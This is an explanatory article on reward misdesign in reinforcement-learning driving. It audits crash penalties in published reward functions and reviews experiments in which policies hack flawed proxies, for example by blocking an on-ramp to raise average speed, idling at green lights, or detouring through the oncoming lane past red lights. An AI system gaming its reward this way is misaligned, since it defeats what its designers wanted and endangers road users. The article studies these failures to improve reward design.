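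The appendix with this calculation mistakenly gives the crash's return as −515.71, which is the formula's value for a collision at zero speed. This did not affect the published break-even probability of 0.9617, which follows from a return of −2,342. The time limit matters more, because if the parked car had to wait four minutes instead of two, it would lose 240 points and the break-even distance would fall to about 0.42 km.

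The other reward, for crossing junctions with a blocked view, broke even at one crash per 0.11 km.

None of the nine rewards required safer driving than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old's. According to Knox and colleagues, even the LeTS-Drive reward would score a policy above break-even if it crashed 2,000 times as often as that teenager. That works out to roughly 2,000 km per police-reported crash for the drunk teenager and roughly 75,000 km, 37 times as far, for a sober one. If these figures bound the risk that US society accepts, a reward should break even somewhere between them. In the example with 1 point per kilometre, the crash penalty would have to be between 2,000 and 75,000 points instead of 10.

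The comparison is rough because police reports miss many minor scrapes that a simulator would count as collisions, which makes the human drivers look safer than they are. But closing a 2,000-fold gap would take a great many unreported scrapes.

### Loopholes, omissions and double counting

The fourth check starts from a trained policy. If the policy keeps doing something undesirable, the designer should find out whether that behavior increases its reward. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers. The only loophole they point to is the racing car's tendency to stay in the middle of the track. They suspect that designers noticed the worst loopholes while tuning their rewards and closed them before publication, so loopholes are probably more common than they appear from published papers.

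The fifth check is for missing outcomes. Outcomes that a reward leaves out don't affect the score, so a policy rewarded for progress but not for passenger comfort may accelerate and brake hard. Knox and colleagues list what a driving reward might need to cover: progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the car. Most short rewards leave out many of these. The reward for blocked-view junctions has three terms, for time, collisions and reaching the other side, so it would give the same score to a smooth crossing and a violent one that took equally long.

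Adding terms can create the opposite problem, which the sixth check covers. Suppose a reward penalises both collisions and repair costs. Both terms count damage to the car, so the designer may unintentionally penalise it twice. Deleting either term doesn't solve this, because only the collision term covers injuries and only the repair term covers wear from rough driving. The designer has to split the collision penalty into parts and remove the part for repairs.

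The eighth check (the seventh, trial-and-error tuning, is covered below) is whether a paper describes the problem fully enough for anyone else to examine it. Only one of the ten papers gave its full reward function, discount factor, rules for ending a drive and time-step length. Step length matters because many reward functions give a reward at every step but penalise a crash only once. Halving the step length doubles the reward per kilometre without changing the crash penalty, which becomes half as large relative to the reward for driving. For one highway-driving paper, even the first author did not know how long a step lasted in simulated time, so the audit used an assumed rate of 30 steps per second.

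### Tuning by trial and error

Knox and colleagues asked authors how they had designed their reward functions. All eight groups that replied had done much the same thing. They wrote a weighted sum, trained a policy, looked at how it drove, and changed the weights or terms until they were satisfied.

This is understandable, but it fits the reward to one learning algorithm, one set of roads and one length of training. Comparisons between algorithms will then tend to favour the one the designers used for tuning. The theory of proxy failure makes the length of training a particular worry. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers try out candidate rewards in short runs and then train for longer with the one they choose. In the toy example above, a short run that stopped at a progress of 0.5 would show the designer the best driving the reward ever produces, without revealing the decline that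 follows.

Knox and colleagues knew of no research on the consequences of this practice when they wrote. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) have since provided some relevant evidence in *CaRL*, where they trained policies in CARLA with two different rewards. One, from an earlier method called Roach, adds up terms for matching a desired speed, position and heading. The other, their own simpler design, is based on how much of the route the car completes. They also varied the size of the mini-batch, the number of recorded steps the algorithm uses for each update of the network. The table gives the average driving score, which runs up to 100 and combines route completion with deductions for infractions.

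| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

A designer choosing between the two rewards by trial and error would have kept the Roach reward with the smaller mini-batch and the other reward with the larger one, even though the task was the same.

Knox and colleagues accept trial-and-error reward design in two cases. A designer may tune shaping rewards this way, as long as they are kept separate from the true reward. If watching a policy drive teaches the designer something about what people want, the designer should change the reward to reflect it.

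"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" suggests expressing every reward term in money, so that designers don't choose weights by feel. Some prices already exist, such as the $11.6 million at which the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life in 2020. Suppose that one crash in a thousand kills someone and that a kilometre of travel is worth a dollar (both figures are invented for illustration). The risk of death alone then makes a crash cost $11,600, so driving breaks even at one crash per 11,600 km. That is between the distances that drunk and sober teenage drivers travel per crash. The break-even distances for all nine audited rewards were far shorter than both.

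### Two recent rewards

Designers have had time to respond to the survey. Jaeger and colleagues cite it and set out to avoid the trade-offs of shaped rewards. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and they hope to use those policies in a real car there. The calculations below apply the second and third checks to the reward from each paper and do not come from either paper.

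The CaRL reward at each step is

$$r_t = RC_t\prod_i p_{i,t} - T.$$

$RC_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car completed during the step. The factors $p_{i,t}$ lie between 0 and 1 and reduce the reward for offences such as speeding or straying from the lane. A collision ends the drive and subtracts a penalty $T$ of 1 point. The training routes in CARLA are 1 km long, so a clean drive earns 100 points, a drive that crashes halfway earns $50-1=49$ and a parked car earns 0. The reward fails the second check because the penalty for a crash equals the reward for only 10 metres of progress, so a policy that crashes every 11 metres still scores higher than a parked car. The penalty would have to be 7.5 million points for a policy with the sober teenager's crash rate to score the same as a parked car.

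A crash loses more than the 1-point penalty, because it also ends the drive and forfeits the remaining reward. A car that crashes halfway loses 1 point plus the 50 it could still have earned. This creates a good incentive for a moving car to avoid crashing, although the incentive weakens as the car nears its destination. The forfeited 50 points do not make driving worse than staying parked, because a parked car would never have earned them.

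Discounting weakens the deterrent further. CaRL discounts future reward by 1% per step, at ten steps a second. A car doing 36 km/h earns 0.1 points per step, so the rest of a long drive is worth only about $0.1/0.01=10$ points, and a crash loses about 11 points rather than 51. If this car can pull out immediately or wait one second for a safer gap, waiting reduces the value of the drive from 10 to about 9.04. The reward therefore favors pulling out if the chance of a crash is below roughly 9%, which is far too high a risk to take to save one second.

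One of the soft penalties, for near misses, largely fixes this. If the paths of the car and another road user would overlap within a second at their current speeds, the car's reward is halved for the next 500 steps. Pulling out into such a gap is then worth about 5 points even if nothing goes wrong, so the car should wait. The comparison with a parked car leaves out this penalty, which in this example discourages dangerous driving far more than the crash penalty does.

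For nuPlan, where each scene lasts 15 seconds, Jaeger and colleagues changed the reward so that 60 of the 100 points come from staying in the scene without a serious infraction, because a car that finished its route early would otherwise have had no reward left to lose. The change also reverses the result of the second check. A car that stood still safely for the whole scene would earn 60 points, while one that crashed halfway would earn $0.4\times49+30=49.6$ points.

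The Tartu reward gives 0.25 points for each waypoint, and the waypoints are about five seconds apart at the speed limit. A collision with another vehicle deducts $C(1+0.1v)$ points, where $v$ is the speed in metres per second. Sisask and colleagues vary $C$ between 0 and 1 during training, so that the simulated traffic includes both reckless and careful drivers, and set it to 1 when testing the policy. At 50 km/h with $C=1$, the waypoints are 69 m apart and a collision deducts 2.39 points, the reward for between nine and ten waypoints, so the break-even distance is about 660 m per crash. Small rewards for moving and for lane position change this by less than a tenth. On a route with the maximum of eight waypoints, a crash halfway scores $1-2.39=-1.39$, so this reward passes the second check. It would fail with $C$ below about 0.42, as expected for a simulated reckless driver.

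| Reward | Parked | Crash halfway | Completed | Break-even distance per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, 2017 | 0 | 501 | 1,003 | under 1 m |
| Blocked-view junctions, 2018 | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 | 110 m |
| LeTS-Drive, 2019 | −120 | −2,342 | −31 | 1.02 km |
| Jaeger and colleagues, in CARLA | 0 | 49 | 100 | 10 m |
| Sisask and colleagues, at 50 km/h | 0 | −1.39 | 2 | 660 m |

Neither of the newer reward functions is stricter than LeTS-Drive's, and all five tolerate crash rates thousands of times higher than that of sober teenagers, whom the law allows to drive.

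An audit shows which drives a reward ranks above others, but not which drives a policy will learn to make, so the last column does not predict how often the policies will crash. Under the CaRL reward, a car earns the highest possible return by completing its route without any infraction, so a policy capable of driving perfectly has nothing to gain from crashing. Sisask and colleagues modelled their reward on that of an earlier system, Gigaflow, whose developers reported more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or departures from the road. Evidently, a policy trained on a lenient reward does not always exploit the leniency. The leniency matters most when a policy can't avoid every crash and has to trade risk against progress, as any car on a real road does.

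An audit also covers only the comparisons the auditor thinks to make. The Tartu policies sometimes got past red lights by using the oncoming lane, and comparing parked, crashed and completed drives would not have revealed that this was possible.

### Policies that refuse to drive

A serious objection to demanding large crash penalties is that they can teach a policy to stay still early in training, when it crashes constantly. If the policy crashes once per kilometre, and the reward is 1 point per kilometre with a penalty of 75,000 per crash, it loses an average of 74,999 points per kilometre, so its best option is to stop. That is the right decision for a car that drives so badly, but the policy can't learn to drive better if the car never moves.

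Jaeger and colleagues chose their penalty with this in mind. They write that it has to be small enough that, early in training, the policy isn't punished for setting off. They also point to an earlier method whose reward consisted only of penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. If the surrounding traffic reacts to the car, the best policy under that reward is to stand still forever. The method's policy drove only because it also imitated human drivers and because, in log replay, other cars will run into one that stays still. *DriveMind* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2025) includes two baselines whose only reward term is a collision penalty, so again no policy can score higher than a parked car. The paper measures average speed and route completion as well as collisions, which is essential because a stationary policy would look very safe on collisions alone.

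Besides heavy crash penalties, rewards that a stationary car can collect may also teach a policy not to drive. With the larger mini-batch, the Roach policy that scored 2 had learned not to drive at all on many routes, because a stationary car still collected good rewards for its position and heading. Jaeger and colleagues had the same problem when they rebuilt their own reward to match nuPlan's scoring formula, a weighted sum of progress, time to collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort. A parked car gets full marks for the last three terms, which carry 11/16 of the weight. The policy avoided this problem in nuPlan because each scene starts with the car already moving at the human driver's speed. In CARLA, the same reward made the driving worse. A designer whose policy won't move should therefore check how much reward a stationary car collects before deciding that the crash penalty is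 too high.

Knox and colleagues suggest two ways to address the objection. Training can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, so that setting off is worthwhile from the start. Alternatively, designers can set the true crash penalty at a level society would accept, begin training with a much smaller one, and raise it as the policy improves. The smaller penalty is a temporary form of reward shaping, and the policy finishes training on the true reward.

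The break-even formula limits how fast the penalty could rise. With a reward of 1 point per kilometre, the penalty in points has to stay below the number of kilometres the policy currently drives per crash, or stopping becomes the better option again. For a policy that crashes every 500 m, the penalty has to be under half a point, and the policy would need to reach 75,000 km per crash before the penalty could rise to the sober teenager's. Knox and colleagues did not test raising the penalty in stages, and they left it to others to show that policies can learn from rewards that pass their checks. Anyone who tries it will also have to measure the crash rate at each stage, which takes longer as crashes become rarer. If they stop partway, the policy will have trained only with the penalties reached by then, even if they specified a stricter one at the start.

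## Controlled experiments in simulated traffic

An audit can find a fault in a reward function, but researchers have to train a policy to see whether it learns to exploit the fault. To measure the harm, they also need a true reward, and nobody has one for real driving. They therefore choose a task simple enough that they can write the true reward themselves. They also write a flawed proxy, train policies on the proxy alone, and then score the trained policies on both rewards.

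In 2022, Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed proxies for four tasks. Four of the proxies were for a traffic task, which several other groups have since reused.

### The traffic task

The experiments run in Flow, which extends the traffic simulator SUMO. The policy controls a few automated cars. The simulated human drivers around them follow the Intelligent Driver Model, in which a car goes as fast as it can but slows down when it gets too close to the car in front. For each automated car, the policy receives the position and speed of that car and of the cars directly ahead and behind, and returns an acceleration.

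The experiments use two road layouts. In one, cars from an on-ramp merge onto a highway. In the other, one to four automated cars and 10 to 20 human drivers pass through a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to two and then to one.

The true reward favours short commutes and little acceleration. Liu and colleagues, who reused the on-ramp task, list its terms as commute time, acceleration and headway (the gap to the car in front), with weights of 1, 1 and 0.1. Their proxy replaces commute time with speed and keeps the other terms and all the weights. If a policy trained on this proxy scores poorly on the true reward, that substitution is the likely cause.

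### Three kinds of flaw

Pan and colleagues sort flawed proxies into three kinds:

- **Misweighting** means that the proxy measures the right things but gets their relative importance wrong. If the true reward penalises acceleration because of carbon emissions, a proxy that gives acceleration too little weight under-penalises emissions. The toy driver's proxy, which counted near misses at a fifth of their true weight, had this flaw.
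- **Ontological** errors occur when the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same idea. Congestion could mean long commutes or low speeds, and the two usually go together.
- **Scope** errors occur when the proxy measures the right quantity over too small an area or too short a time. A city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

The table gives the results for the four traffic proxies.

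| Kind of flaw | Proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Was there a sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Misweighting | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Ontological | Rewards speed instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Scope | Monitors speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |

Three of the four proxies lowered the true reward. The policy outputs only acceleration, so in the lane-change case the simulator presumably makes the lane changes and the policy can only influence how often they happen.

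Labels that Pan and colleagues assigned to test anomaly detectors complicate the harmless result in the top row. They labelled some of their policies by true reward, and in the two traffic tasks with misweighted proxies they labelled 7 of 10 and 9 of 12 policies problematic. But one author assigned the labels by comparing policies with each other, and only 7 of the 23 on-ramp policies trained on speed were labelled problematic, even though that proxy clearly did harm. The share labelled problematic probably depends mostly on which policies were tested.

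### The blocked on-ramp

In the ontological case, where speed replaces commute time, policies with small networks merge and slow the highway traffic slightly. Policies with larger networks stop the car on the ramp instead of merging, which raises the average speed but makes the average commute much longer. Laidlaw and colleagues reproduced this behaviour and say the stopped car also blocks the cars behind it.

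Some invented numbers show why the proxy prefers a blocked ramp. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the ramp car stops, the others do 30 m/s. If it merges, all 21 cars slow to 25 m/s. The average speeds are

$$\text{blocked: }\frac{20\times 30+0}{21}\approx 28.6\text{ m/s}, \qquad \text{merged: }\frac{21\times 25}{21}=25\text{ m/s}.$$

The blocked ramp wins by 3.6 m/s.

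Suppose each car has 600 m to travel. If the car on the ramp merges, all 21 cars take 24 seconds, for a total of 504 seconds. If it blocks the ramp, the 20 highway cars take 20 seconds each, for a total of 400 seconds plus however long the stopped car waits. Blocking the ramp therefore also gives a lower total travel time if the wait is under 104 seconds. After that, the total is higher than with merging and keeps growing for as long as the car stays there, while the average speed of the 21 cars remains at 28.6 m/s.

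Whether blocking the ramp scores higher than merging also depends on how busy the highway is. With the same speeds but only four highway cars, blocking the ramp gives an average speed of 24 m/s and merging still gives 25 m/s, so merging scores higher on the proxy. A designer who tested this reward in light traffic would see nothing wrong with it.

Average speed isn't an absurd choice that only a researcher looking for trouble would make. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sketches a hypothetical deployment of a Flow policy that smooths out stop-and-go traffic at a freeway exit, with the reward

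$$r(t)=|v_{\text{des}}|-|v_{\text{des}}-v(t)|-\alpha\sum_i \max[h_{\max}-h_i(t),\,0].$$

Here $v(t)$ is the overall speed of the traffic, $v_{\text{des}}$ is the desired speed, $h_i$ is the headway of automated car $i$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty for following too closely. As long as traffic is no faster than desired, the first two terms add up to $v(t)$, so the reward is the overall speed minus the headway penalty. It has no term for how long anyone's trip takes. In the invented history of this deployment, stakeholders complain and the operators have to add new oversight metrics.

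### Larger networks and finer control

Pan and colleagues varied the width and depth of their networks, changing the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. Larger networks tended to earn more proxy reward and less true reward. With all three harmful traffic proxies, the true reward dropped sharply at some network size because the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call these shifts phase transitions.

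A sudden shift makes sense on the ramp, where a car either merges or doesn't, but it is hard to predict. A developer who trained a series of small networks would see rising scores and cars that merge properly, with no sign that the next larger network would park on the ramp. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating from visible trends is not enough to ensure safety.

Stopping the car and keeping it stopped is about as simple as a driving policy can be, so it is a little odd that this behaviour takes a larger network. Perhaps the larger networks were better at finding it, since braking lowers the average speed at first and the benefit comes only later, when the highway traffic passes without having to slow down. Pan and colleagues point out that larger models aren't always more capable, so they also tested other ways of making a policy more capable.

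One experiment varied how finely the policy could control acceleration. It kept the network size fixed and rounded the policy's chosen acceleration to the nearest multiple of a step size. With steps of 1 m/s², for example, a choice of 0.4 m/s² became 0. As the steps got smaller, the true reward fell but the proxy reward stayed roughly constant, so a developer watching only the training score would have missed the decline.

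The experiment on longer training used an Atari game instead of traffic. The proxy and true rewards rose together at first, then the true reward fell while the proxy kept rising. The traffic results compare policies with different networks or controls, so they don't show the rise and fall within one training run that early stopping is meant to catch.

### Correlation depends on who is driving

Pan and colleagues checked whether these proxies were poor measures from the start by calculating the correlation between the proxy and true rewards over 30 simulated runs of a policy. They did this for a version from the first 1% of training and for the version with the highest proxy reward. Hacking occurred even though the correlation was strongly positive in most cases. The correlation was lower for the trained version.

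The two rewards were negatively correlated only in the on-ramp case, so by this measure speed was a bad proxy for short commutes all along. Across all the tasks, this pair led to the most hacking, and very highly correlated pairs led to none.

Laidlaw and colleagues also measured the correlation in the on-ramp task and found it clearly positive. This is compatible with Pan and colleagues' result because the two studies sampled different driving. Laidlaw and colleagues took individual moments from a policy that imitates ordinary drivers, whose commutes are shorter when traffic moves faster. Pan and colleagues took whole runs from policies being trained for speed. If such a policy stops on the ramp in some runs and merges in others, the runs with the fastest traffic will also have the longest commutes.

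A designer who checks a proxy before training would most likely use records of ordinary traffic. On this task, those records would make speed look like a good proxy.

### Keeping the policy close to a trusted driver

Laidlaw and colleagues used the on-ramp task to test their penalty for departing from a base policy. They generated driving data with the Intelligent Driver Model and trained a base policy to imitate it. Each new policy started as a copy of the base policy and was then trained to maximize average speed minus the penalty.

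The experiments compared several penalties. An action penalty measures how differently the two policies would act in the situations that the new policy meets. An occupancy penalty measures how differently the policies divide their time among situations, and can also include the actions they take there. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs for each penalty at its best strength, using the chi-squared measure of difference. Values closer to zero are better.

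| Policy | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Trained on the proxy, no penalty | −57.38 |
| Base policy | −2.28 |
| Trained on the proxy, occupancy penalty (situations only) | −2.18 |
| Trained on the proxy, action penalty | −1.29 |
| Trained on the proxy, occupancy penalty (situations and actions) | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

Without a penalty, training on the proxy made the base policy's true reward about 25 times worse. With the best occupancy penalty, training on the same proxy closed 84% of the gap in true reward between the base policy and the policy trained on the true reward.

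In the bottom row, the true reward replaced the proxy while the simulator, roads and learning algorithm stayed the same. That change alone turned a very bad policy into the best one in the table, so the proxy must have caused the bad driving. The early CARLA results are weaker evidence about cause, because weak learning or unfamiliar roads could explain them.

The action penalty closed 73% of the gap, nearly as much as the best occupancy penalty, even though in theory an action penalty can't guarantee any improvement. In a blood-glucose task from the same study, it didn't improve on the base policy at all. The action penalty may work well on the ramp because the base policy would pull away, so a policy that keeps the car parked differs from it in action at every step. Traffic is therefore a weak test of whether small differences in action can add up to a large difference in behaviour.

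The strength of the penalty matters a lot, and mistakes in one direction are much worse than in the other. These are the results for the occupancy penalty on situations and actions:

| Penalty strength | Median true reward (thousands) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | −54.35 | 2.81 |
| 0.00002 | −1.35 | 30.28 |
| 0.00004 | −1.15 | 0.06 |
| 0.0001 | −1.38 | 0.29 |
| 0.0002 | −1.85 | 0.29 |

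With a penalty of 0.00001, the policy still hacks the reward. At 0.00002, the median looks fine, but the standard deviation is so large that at least one of the five runs must have gone badly wrong. The strongest penalty sacrifices some improvement, but the resulting policy still outperforms the base policy.

This is useful because a designer doesn't know the right strength in advance. In Laidlaw and colleagues' theory, it is $\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $r$ is the correlation between the rewards and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the base policy, which they put at 0.0002 for this task. By that formula, the best strength in the table corresponds to a correlation of about 0.98. Liu and colleagues chose a correlation of 0.3, which gives a strength of about 0.00019. A designer who assumed no correlation would use 0.0002, the strongest penalty tested, and would still have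 got a better policy than the base. But with the penalty on situations alone, that strength gave −2.46, slightly worse than the base policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues also chose their training settings mainly to ensure that hacking would occur when there was no penalty. This is a sensible way to test a remedy, since the test only works if hacking occurs without it. But it means we can't infer from their experiment how often hacking would occur when a designer wasn't trying to produce it.

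### Later experiments on the same task

Liu and colleagues also tested a version of their worst-case training that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of terms the designer already knows, with only the weights uncertain. This version gave the best worst-case results as long as the assumption held. It did less well when the test reward included terms missing from the proxy, while the general version lost very little.

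In the ramp scenario, the reward omits commute time. Preparing for every possible weight on speed, acceleration and headway protects against misweighting, but it can't fully protect against omitting what people wanted. The designer would need to suspect an ontological error before choosing between the two versions.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* takes a different approach, which is to correct the proxy. Training on speed again produced cars that blocked the ramp. The method then repeats a short loop:

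1. It compares runs of the trained policy with runs of a reference policy that imitates human drivers, and collects preferences between them.
2. It trains a second network to add a correction to the proxy, so that the corrected reward agrees with the preferences. Where the proxy had ranked two runs wrongly, the method prefers to lower the reward of the worse run over raising that of the better one.
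3. It trains a new policy on the corrected reward.

The resulting traffic policies outperformed the reference policy. Training longer on the corrected reward gave equal or better driving, so the extra optimisation did not bring back the blocked ramp. The method's advantage over others was smallest in traffic, where after two corrections it only matched a method that learns a reward from preferences without any proxy. On the other tasks, it beat all the alternatives.

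The experimenters generated the preferences from the true reward, with some random errors, instead of collecting them from people. This is standard practice and much cheaper than hiring raters, but it assumes that people comparing two runs would notice what the true reward measures. A rater who watched only the highway might well prefer the run with the blocked ramp.

Optimisation can also be strengthened by changing the search method, not just by enlarging the network. *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (2026) takes the traffic settings and reward function from Pan and colleagues but finds policies with a language model instead of reinforcement learning. This method, PromptPO, substantially outperformed the best traffic policy that reinforcement learning found with the same amount of simulated experience. A better optimiser is useful if the reward is right,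 but if the reward is a flawed proxy, it may just be quicker to find exploits such as the blocked ramp.

Several groups have now produced the blocked ramp, so it is not specific to one team's code or training runs. But they all used the same simulator and nearly the same rewards. Repeating the experiment on this ramp adds little evidence about other roads or other flaws.

### A true reward that researchers chose

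The researchers choose which reward counts as the "true" one in these experiments. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) defines two different true rewards for its traffic task, and a policy could do well on one and badly on the other.

In the blood-glucose task, Pan and colleagues treated a patient's health risk as the proxy and the cost of treatment as the true reward, on the grounds that a poorer patient may choose the cheapest plan. Laidlaw and colleagues made cost the proxy and health the true reward. A policy that keeps the patient healthy at great expense therefore counts as a failure in the first study and a success in the second.

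Commute time, acceleration and headway cover very little of what people want from a driver, though the choice of commute time seems hard to dispute, since nobody wants to be stuck on an on-ramp. Liu and colleagues' list has no term for collisions or for breaking the law, so even the policy trained on the true reward might do badly in an audit. The experiments also don't compare policies with recorded human driving. The base policy imitates a formula for human driving, so a policy that beats it may not drive better than a person.

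The task is also closer to traffic management than to driving a robotaxi. The policy in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* receives 50 numbers that describe the traffic, returns ten accelerations, and is scored on the flow of traffic as a whole. Most of the published driving reward functions discussed earlier reward a car for its own progress, so a car stopped on a ramp would earn no progress reward, however fast the other traffic moved. A company that scored a whole fleet on its average speed would be more exposed to this exploit.

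Other exploits can't occur in this task because the controlled cars can only accelerate or brake. For example, no policy here could learn to use the oncoming lane to get past a red light, as the Tartu policies did.

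## Exploits found by inspecting trained policies

In the on-ramp experiments, the researchers deliberately wrote flaws into the reward. Designers have also found unintended flaws by training a policy to drive as well as possible, noticing odd behaviour, and watching recordings until they could trace it to the reward, the simulator or the test.

### Waiting at green lights

The Roach reward is based on how closely a car matches a desired speed, position and heading, which hand-written rules compute. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stopped car gets the full speed reward. When Jaeger and colleagues trained policies on this reward, some policies learned to stay stopped after the light had turned green.

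The speed term of Think2Drive, a later method with a similar reward, can stand in for Roach's own to show why this pays:

$$r_{\text{speed}}=1-\frac{|v-v_{\text{target}}|}{7.5}$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed and $v_{\text{target}}$ is the desired speed, both in metres per second. The highest speed that Roach's reward encourages is 6 m/s, so the table uses that as the target when the road is clear.

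| Situation | Speed | Target | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing at a red light | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Driving at the target speed | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Driving hesitantly | 4 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Standing at a green light | 0 | 6 | 0.2 |

A car stopped at a red light earns as much as one driving perfectly and more than one driving hesitantly. CARLA's lights tend to have long reds and short greens. At a hypothetical light that is red for 30 seconds and green for 10, a car that never moves averages 0.8 points per step over the cycle, which is more than it would earn by driving at 4 m/s, with no risk of a collision.

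The total has no upper limit either. A 1 km route at 6 m/s takes 167 seconds, so at ten steps a second a perfect drive collects 1,667 points from this term. If nothing ends the drive, a car that stays stopped through one light after another passes that total after about 208 seconds.

Discounting makes waiting less attractive. At Roach's rate of 1% per step, driving perfectly from now on is worth 100 points, and driving at a steady 4 m/s is worth about 73. Standing still at a green light is worth about 48 if ten seconds of green remain and about 83 if two seconds remain. A perfect driver should therefore never wait, but a policy that can only manage 4 m/s should go at the start of a green light and wait near the end of one.

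An early model, trained on roughly 2 million steps of experience, was stopped at a green light. In many training runs this behavior later disappeared, but the finished policies still slowed down as they approached green lights. In one recording the car slows from 4 to 3 m/s before the light, then speeds up to 5 m/s after it. Jaeger and colleagues presume that slowing down improves the car's chance of catching the next red. The recordings fit this explanation fairly well, and the arithmetic makes it plausible, but a recording can't confirm it because a policy might also slow down because junctions are dangerous.

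The drop in driving score with the Roach reward, from 34 to 2 at the larger mini-batch size, is a separate problem. It was a failure of optimisation, since the policies missed speed reward that a moving car would have collected. By the end of training they had begun to accelerate but had not learned to steer. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that larger mini-batches smooth out the updates and make it harder for training to leave a poor solution. In another of their experiments, raising the learning rate in Roach's original settings reduced the driving score from 22 to 2 with no change to the reward.

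### A reward with a fixed total

To remedy this, Jaeger and colleagues proposed the CaRL reward, which multiplies route progress by penalty factors. A car stopped at a light makes no progress along its route, so it earns nothing whether the light is red or green. The whole route is worth 100 points however long the drive takes, so a policy cannot collect reward indefinitely.

Roach adds its reward terms together, so a good position and heading can partly make up for a speed of zero. CaRL instead multiplies the reward for progress by its other factors, so a stationary car earns nothing. The speeding factor falls linearly from 1 at the speed limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it. On a 1 km route with a 30 km/h limit, a car driving at 30 km/h earns about 0.083 points per step. At 34 km/h it covers more ground, but the factor of 0.5 cuts its reward to about 0.047. It can't earn the lost points later,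 because each stretch of road is rewarded only once.

The factor is 0 on the sidewalk and in oncoming lanes. Driving 20 m in the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle therefore takes away 2 of the 100 points. A collision early in the route would deduct far more, so the policy still scores higher by swerving when it must.

Jaeger and colleagues kept the comfort factor above 0 because an untrained policy can't avoid driving uncomfortably, and with a factor of 0 it would get no reward to learn from. They also kept one hint about how to drive, a factor that falls as the car drifts from the lane centre. Without it, policies still learned to drive but used the whole road surface without regard to lanes. This factor is still reward shaping by Knox and colleagues' definition, so the CaRL reward has some shaping, though less than Roach's.

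A policy trained on the CaRL reward for 300 million steps of experience had a driving score of 64 on longest6 v2, a CARLA benchmark of 36 routes with staged hazards. Roach scored 22 with its original settings. A planner that imitates a rule-based driver scored 62, and the rule-based driver itself, which has advance information about the hazards, scored 73.

The new reward explains only part of the jump from 22 to 64. The CaRL policy also had 30 times as much experience as Roach, different training settings and a wider view of the road. With 10 million steps and the better mini-batch size for each reward, the scores were 34 for Roach and 38 for CaRL. The CaRL reward helped more by continuing to work as mini-batches grew, which made it practical to train on far more data. Increasing the mini-batch size and the amount of data together raised the score from 31 to 64.

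The final policy completed 82% of its routes on average, compared with 96% for the imitator, even though progress was its only source of reward. It often missed highway exits, which looks like a lack of skill because missing an exit loses reward.

Before Jaeger and colleagues added the bonus for staying in the scene, the fixed total led their nuPlan policies to drive aggressively to make quick progress and put less weight on avoiding collisions.

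### Lane changes at fixed points

Roach also ends the drive if the car strays more than 3.5 m from the lane chosen by a route-planning algorithm. The algorithm plans lane changes in advance, without regard to traffic. Jaeger and colleagues saw Roach policies change lanes at exactly the planned points. If another car was approaching in the target lane, the policy had to stop on the highway to let it pass, but it often failed to stop and collided. Following the planned route usually earns more reward, because the policy gets no further reward once it leaves the route.

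With the rule removed from the reward and a looser limit of 30 m, policies still followed the planned lane most of the time, because their input image had the route drawn on it. They had apparently learned to follow the drawing and ignore the lane markings. Jaeger and colleagues then drew the route only inside junctions and widened the policy's view. Collisions with vehicles fell by about a third, but route completion dropped from 94% to 63% because the cars took wrong turns. Training on more data later recovered much of the lost route completion.

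A designer who had seen only the lane changes would have had good reason to blame the reward, and would have been half right.

### Passing a red light in the oncoming lane

Sisask and colleagues trained their Tartu policies by self-play, in which copies of one policy drive all the moving vehicles in the simulator. A traffic light is a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction. A car loses up to 1 point for crossing the line on red, and the full point when it drives with its test settings. The line does not reach across the oncoming lane, so a car can use that lane to drive around the line and enter the junction without a penalty.

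The published reward allows a rough estimate of when this is worthwhile. A waypoint earns 0.25 points and takes about five seconds to reach, so each second of waiting delays about 0.05 points.

- Waiting ten seconds, the longest that one red phase lasts in training, costs about 0.5 points.
- Driving straight over the red line costs 1 point.
- Spending one second in the oncoming lane costs about 0.25 points, if the simulator applies its small penalty for facing the wrong way there.

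The detour incurs the smallest penalty when the wait is long, but waiting incurs less if the red light lasts under five seconds. The policy can't observe how long a red light will last. Discounting would shift these figures somewhat.

The training reward could not have exposed this behaviour, because the car broke none of the rules in the reward. Sisask and colleagues discovered it when they tested the policies in CARLA, which recorded many red-light violations. They reviewed 110 of these and estimated that about 16% involved the oncoming lane.

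In the other 84% of cases, the light changed just after the car had crossed the line. Sisask and colleagues think these violations arose because the Tartu simulator and CARLA define the offence differently. The Tartu simulator counts a violation when a car touches the line while the light is red. CARLA also counts one if the light turns red before the car has fully entered the junction, even if the car had already crossed the line. Attributing the benchmark's whole total to reward hacking would therefore overstate the hacking about sixfold. The split is also imprecise because there were only 110 cases. Even if the violations were independent, the true share of detours could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 24%.

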